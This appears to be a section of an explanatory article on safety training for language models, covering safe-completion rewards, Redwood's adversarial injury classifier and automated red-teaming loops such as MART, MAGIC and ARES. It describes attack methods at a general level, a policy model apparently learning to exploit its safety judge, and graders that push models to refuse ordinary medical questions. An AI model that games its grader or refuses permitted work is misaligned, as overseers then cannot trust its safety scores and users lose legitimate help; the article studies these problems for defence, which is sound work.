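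*Safe-completion* training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and more serious violations lower the safety score further. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative. With invented scores, four responses to a risky request might compare like this:

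| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A flat refusal now gets a low score, unlike in Llama 2's training, where helpfulness did not count on prompts tagged as risky. But because the scores are multiplied, enough extra helpfulness can make up for a minor violation, a weakness shown in the last row.

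OpenAI tested the idea by training two models that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. It ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the additional failures were probably less severe.

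An automated grader also rated the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model gained more than a point on malicious prompts. A flat refusal always scored 1 and a refusal with safety information could score 2, so the model could gain a point just by adding safety information to its refusals. The gain was small on benign prompts, where over-refusal would appear. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method improves refusals than that it prevents unnecessary ones.

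As a check on the grader, three to five people compared the models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Because the reviewers applied their own standards, a more permissive policy can't explain the result.

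Biology is a harder test, because a legitimate researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. Among responses graded unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's posed moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may account for only part of the improvement. The graders were language models, and biologists might have disagreed with them about which details would help an attacker.

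OpenAI still wants models to refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the requested information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make such refusals more useful by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes, so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This approach needs no new ratings, but it does little to reduce over-refusal, because a user whose safe request the model wrongly refuses still won't get the answer.

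## Whether the training holds against new attacks

It is much easier to show that a model resists attacks like those it was trained on than to show that it resists attacks nobody has tried. Once a model is public, developers need it to resist new attacks, because anyone can invent one.

Attacks can also be new to different degrees. A fresh prompt from the same red team is only slightly new, while one made with a method absent from the training is newer. Meta and OpenAI both reported that training on past attacks made Llama 2 and GPT-4 more resistant to attacks but not immune.

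### Keeping injuries out of stories

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test with human attackers by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers chose a task that people without special training could judge. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and it failed if its sentence added an injury to the story. Injury meant illness, death or any other harm to a living person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

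The researchers trained a classifier to discard sentences describing injuries, then attacked and retrained that classifier. They did not train the language model itself to avoid describing injuries, so the experiment tests adversarial training in general, but not reinforcement learning against a reward model.

The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Three rounds of attacks followed:

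1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

After each round, the researchers swapped some ordinary excerpts for adversarial ones and trained a new classifier. The total number of excerpts stayed the same, so a larger dataset can't explain any improvement. Contractors then attacked the classifiers without knowing which one they faced.

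| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences discarded | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. But the contractors had used both kinds of attack to produce training data, so these times measure resistance to familiar attacks. There was some evidence of wider resistance, because classifiers trained only on the earlier rounds were already harder to beat with the tool, which had not been used in their training.

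The contractors' successful attacks also became less serious. The worst of ten sampled against the first classifier was about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final classifier only implied that a character's father was dead. But the classifier evidently still made serious mistakes that the contractors were no longer finding. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found blatant failures with direct injuries, partly because they had different ideas about where to look.

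Labels become less reliable as attacks become more ambiguous. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports that two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary excerpts but on 10.2% of adversarial ones, even though the task was chosen because it was easy to judge.

The training made the classifier neither measurably better nor measurably worse on ordinary stories. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the classifier could have become several times better or worse without the test detecting it. The classifier discarded a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could simply write others, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. This result may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless.

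Ziegler and colleagues define high-stakes reliability as having no catastrophic failures in use. They concluded that training made the classifier more robust to the attacks it was trained on but did not eliminate failures. They called for stronger and more varied attacks and better ways to measure very low failure rates.

### Why human attackers fall behind

Successful training makes the next round of data slower to collect because failures take longer to find. Finding 1,000 failures takes about 217 hours at 13 minutes each, 433 hours at 26 minutes, and 733 hours at 44 minutes without the tool.

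The policy model also changes while people are writing red-team prompts for it. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model's weaknesses can shift as it improves, and that Meta needed several months to gather 14 batches of red-team prompts for Llama 2. The developer may have replaced the model by the time a batch written for it is ready.

Automated loops use a second language model as the attacker and update it along with the policy model. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train such an attacker and failed, partly because they had no automatic way to tell whether a passage described an injury. They rewarded the attacker for passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but these were often harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly flagged. The attacker also kept producing similar examples. Later systems use a reward model or safety classifier to grade every answer, which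 makes them fast, but the grader's accuracy limits their results.

### One round of MART

MART, which stands for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, came from Meta. The attacker and the policy model both started as copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. People wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts, sorted by subject and style as for Llama 2. About 1,700 of these taught the attacker to turn one prompt into a similar one. Each round then went as follows:

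1. The attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The policy model answers the new prompts.
3. One reward model scores each answer for safety, and another scores it for helpfulness.
4. If an answer's safety score is low, the attack has worked. The old and new prompts become a training example for the attacker.
5. If an answer scores well on both safety and helpfulness, it becomes a training example for the policy model.
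6. Both models train on their new examples, and the next round begins.

The helpfulness score keeps flat refusals out of the training data. In one example, the policy model's refusal to write a tweet based on a stereotype scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the model did not train on it. An answer that explained why tax evasion is illegal and suggested lawful ways to save money scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it stayed in the data.

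The policy model learns only from its good answers. When a prompt draws a dangerous answer, the attacker writes variations of that prompt, and the policy model can learn from those it handles well. This may work poorly for dangers that the policy model never handles well, because it has no good answers to learn from.

The safety reward model also measured the results. The table shows violation rates on three sets of prompts.

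| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the original human-written set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's latest prompts | n/a | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The second row is encouraging because different people wrote Anthropic's prompts and MART did not train on them. The third row shows that a fixed test can be misleading. By the second round, the violation rate on the human-written prompts had fallen by two-thirds, but the updated attacker still succeeded nearly a third of the time.

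On the held-out prompts, the violation rate fell by 85% according to the reward model, but only by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to human annotators. The reward model probably undercounted violations by fairly safe models in general, rather than the policy model having learned to exploit it. It also flagged only about half as many violations as people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which had been trained against it.

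The helpfulness reward model scored the final version 3% to 4% lower than the first-round version on Meta's own harmless prompts, and about the same on a public set. Neither set was designed to reveal over-refusal.

Ge and colleagues also trained on a very different kind of attack, which adds machine-generated and often ungrammatical text to a request. These attacks worked well at first but became much less effective after one round of training. This training gave only a mediocre improvement on the human-written prompts, so resistance to one kind of attack may do little against another.

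Eventually only about 10% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round. The researchers suggested bringing in outside red-teamers or other attack methods at that point. An automated attacker that stops finding failures may have exhausted the attacks it can generate, just as Redwood's contractors ran out of ideas.

### Forcing the attacker to move on

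Attackers trained with reinforcement learning often find one weakness and keep exploiting it. One such attacker mostly wrote versions of a question about how to find someone's home address. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) address this by training the policy model to refuse the prompts found so far and then restarting the attacker from scratch. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. After several rounds, the researchers combine the prompts from every round and train the policy model on them.

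The tests covered four policy models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Against six automated attackers, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 39.6% before training to 99.7% afterward. The 39.6% average combines two weak attackers, which failed about 98% of the time, with four attackers trained with reinforcement learning, which failed only about 10% of the time.

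The trained models also resisted attackers whose prompts they had not trained on, which is some evidence of wider resistance. But these attackers closely resembled the one used in training. All six were normally versions of the same small language model, and the reinforcement-learning attackers searched for prompts that would score well with the same classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2.

Prompts collected against the smallest model also helped nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, block more than 97% of attacks. Developers might therefore not need to attack every large model separately.

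The effect on harmless requests is less clear. The policy models learned from refusals, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as before on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it had not begun refusing everything. But these tests are a weak measure of over-refusal because their questions rarely sound dangerous.

Llama Guard 2 both rewarded the attackers and judged the results. One listed attack was a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus. The model suggested tetanus immune globulin, a standard part of treatment, and the classifier flagged this as harmful specialised advice. Training on such examples would teach a model to refuse ordinary medical questions, and each refusal would count as a successful defence in the test.

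### MAGIC and the choice of judge

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train both the attacker and the policy model. The attacker first learns 20 ways to rewrite a request, then trains against the policy model, and the two take turns training. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look like attacks, and these serve the same purpose as GPT-4's boundary prompts.

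The Qwen3Guard classifier supplies the policy model's reward. A safe response earns 1 point and an unsafe one loses 1. Deciding correctly whether to refuse adds 0.5 points, and deciding wrongly subtracts 0.5. Refusing a harmless request therefore earns 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for answering it safely.

The table shows results before and after training. The violation rates are for the adversarial part of a public test, WildGuardTest.

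| Policy model | Violation rate | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmless prompts resembling attacks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% to 2.3% | 94.0% to 94.5% | 99.2% to 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8% to 0.9% | 93.6% to 88.8% | 100% to 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% to 1.2% | 90.8% to 93.2% | 99.2% to 96.8% |

The training made two of the models slightly less helpful and Qwen2.5-14B considerably less helpful. It refused 11.2% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 6.4%, and did worse on a test of ordinary instructions.

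Both Qwen models were trained to give answers that Qwen3Guard rates as safe, and Qwen3Guard also judged their safety in the tests. On 320 plainly worded harmful requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o each found violations in about 25% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's answers. After training, Qwen3Guard found violations in 1.9% of answers and GPT-4o found them in 13.4%. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring. That may be part of the reason, but the two judges' rates nearly matched before training and differed sevenfold afterwards, which is also what one would expect if the model had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard.

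This makes it risky to compare the 2.3% on WildGuardTest with the higher figures from other attacks, because GPT-4o judged those. Keeping to GPT-4o's verdicts gives a fairer picture of how far the training carries over:

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Success before | Success after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker from MAGIC's training | 58.0% | 9.0% | 84% |
| The same base model without attack training | 37.3% | 10.5% | 72% |
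| Plainly worded requests from a different source | 25.6% | 13.4% | 48% |
| Five attack methods developed elsewhere | 43.9% to 75.0% | 11.3% to 54.7% | 27% to 74% |

The policy model improved most against the attacks in the first two rows, which started from requests in the same collection as the training data. It improved against the others too, but one of the outside methods still succeeded more than half the time. Some of the weaker results may reflect unfamiliar subjects more than unfamiliar methods, since the success rate fell by only half even for the plainly worded requests in the third row.

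The improvement was smallest against attackers who carried on a conversation. When an attacker had ten strategies for each harmful goal, at least one worked for 94.9% of goals before training and for 85.4% after.

A policy model trained on a fixed set of plain harmful prompts, with no attacker, had a violation rate of 12.7% on another adversarial test, compared with 19.8% for the model trained with the full method. But it also answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, while the full method's model answered 96.8%. In this experiment, the evolving attacker mainly helped the policy model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

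Wen and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee. Suppose that a response is safe if its reward is zero or more, and that every prompt has at least one safe response, such as a refusal. A model that gives the highest-reward response to every possible prompt is then always safe, because that response scores at least as high as any safe one. But real training covers only the prompts that the attacker finds, and the reward comes from Qwen3Guard. If Qwen3Guard misclassifies a dangerous answer as safe, that answer also counts as safe under the theorem.

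*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models under five types of attack and finds that their ranking depends on how one measures success, so a different judge can change which model looks safest.

A cleaner test of new attacks would leave whole types of attack out of training and keep everything else the same. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) does this for a different defence, which adjusts the parts of a model that control which earlier words it draws on. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, with 10.3% over-refusal. Adding two types of disguised attack to the training barely changed the results, which were 96.6% and 10.1%. The same experiment with MART or MAGIC would show whether training on disguised attacks matters for them.

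### Failures that the reward model shares

If the policy model gives a dangerous answer and the reward model scores it highly, further training will reinforce the mistake. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, look for these shared failures. Their attacker combines a subject, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, then writes one harmful answer and one safe answer. The policy model answers the prompt as well. A judge, which is another language model, rates the policy model's answer, and the reward model is tested separately. The result determines what to repair:

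| Policy model's answer | Reward model's mistake | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores the attacker's harmful answer highly | Reward model |
| Harmful | None, since it gives the answer a low score | Policy model |
| Harmful | Scores the answer highly | Both |

The researchers first fix the reward model by training it to prefer the safe answers, then use it to train the policy model. They add general helpfulness data and examples that discourage over-refusal.

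ARES was tested on Qwen3-1.7B, a small policy model, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, training with ARES on 4,000 examples raised the share of answers that the judge rated completely safe from 75% to 95%. Training on about 10,800 general safety comparisons reached only 88%. With ARES, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%, and would have reached 19% without the examples that discourage over-refusal.

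Repairing both models seems to have helped. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy model, using 3,000 successful attacks, it scored 86% on HarmBench. The full method, which repairs both models, scored 91% with 2,000 examples.

When the researchers attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This is a large improvement, but it measures resistance to a familiar attacker that was still combining the same kinds of subjects and tactics. HarmBench is better evidence of wider resistance because its requests came from a different source. The researchers say that ARES is not designed to stop some specialised attacks, including those that add machine-generated text, and that it may miss problems in long conversations.

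### Whether expert judgement survives the loop

When models write the prompts, answer them and grade the answers, human judgement enters mainly through the grader. A grader could reflect expert judgement if it were trained on clinicians' ratings or followed a rubric that chemists wrote. But the graders in these systems were general-purpose safety models, and no clinician or chemist checked the answers during training.

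ARES came closest to an expert check. Three researchers in language-model security labelled 100 answers from the first round of attacks as safe or unsafe. They agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones, which is good evidence that the judge could recognise a refusal and an obviously harmful answer. But the researchers may not have had the expertise of a clinician or chemist. The check also came before the repair, so it doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable on the repaired model's answers.

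More rounds of training can't supply knowledge that the grader lacks. Ziegler and colleagues, explaining why their automated attacker had failed, pointed out that if a language model contained knowledge that their best classifier lacked, they could extract it to build a better classifier. If the grader can't recognise a dangerous dose, the attacker gets no reward for provoking one and the policy model gets no penalty for giving it. The violation rate can fall to zero while the model still gives dangerous doses.

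Experts don't need to rate everything to catch such errors. If clinicians read 300 randomly chosen medical answers that the grader had passed and found none dangerous, the share of dangerous answers among all the medical answers it passed would probably be below 1%. Experts could also start with answers on which two graders disagree. If Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o graded the same 320 answers from MAGIC's trained model, they must have disagreed on at least 37, few enough for specialists in the relevant subjects to read them all.
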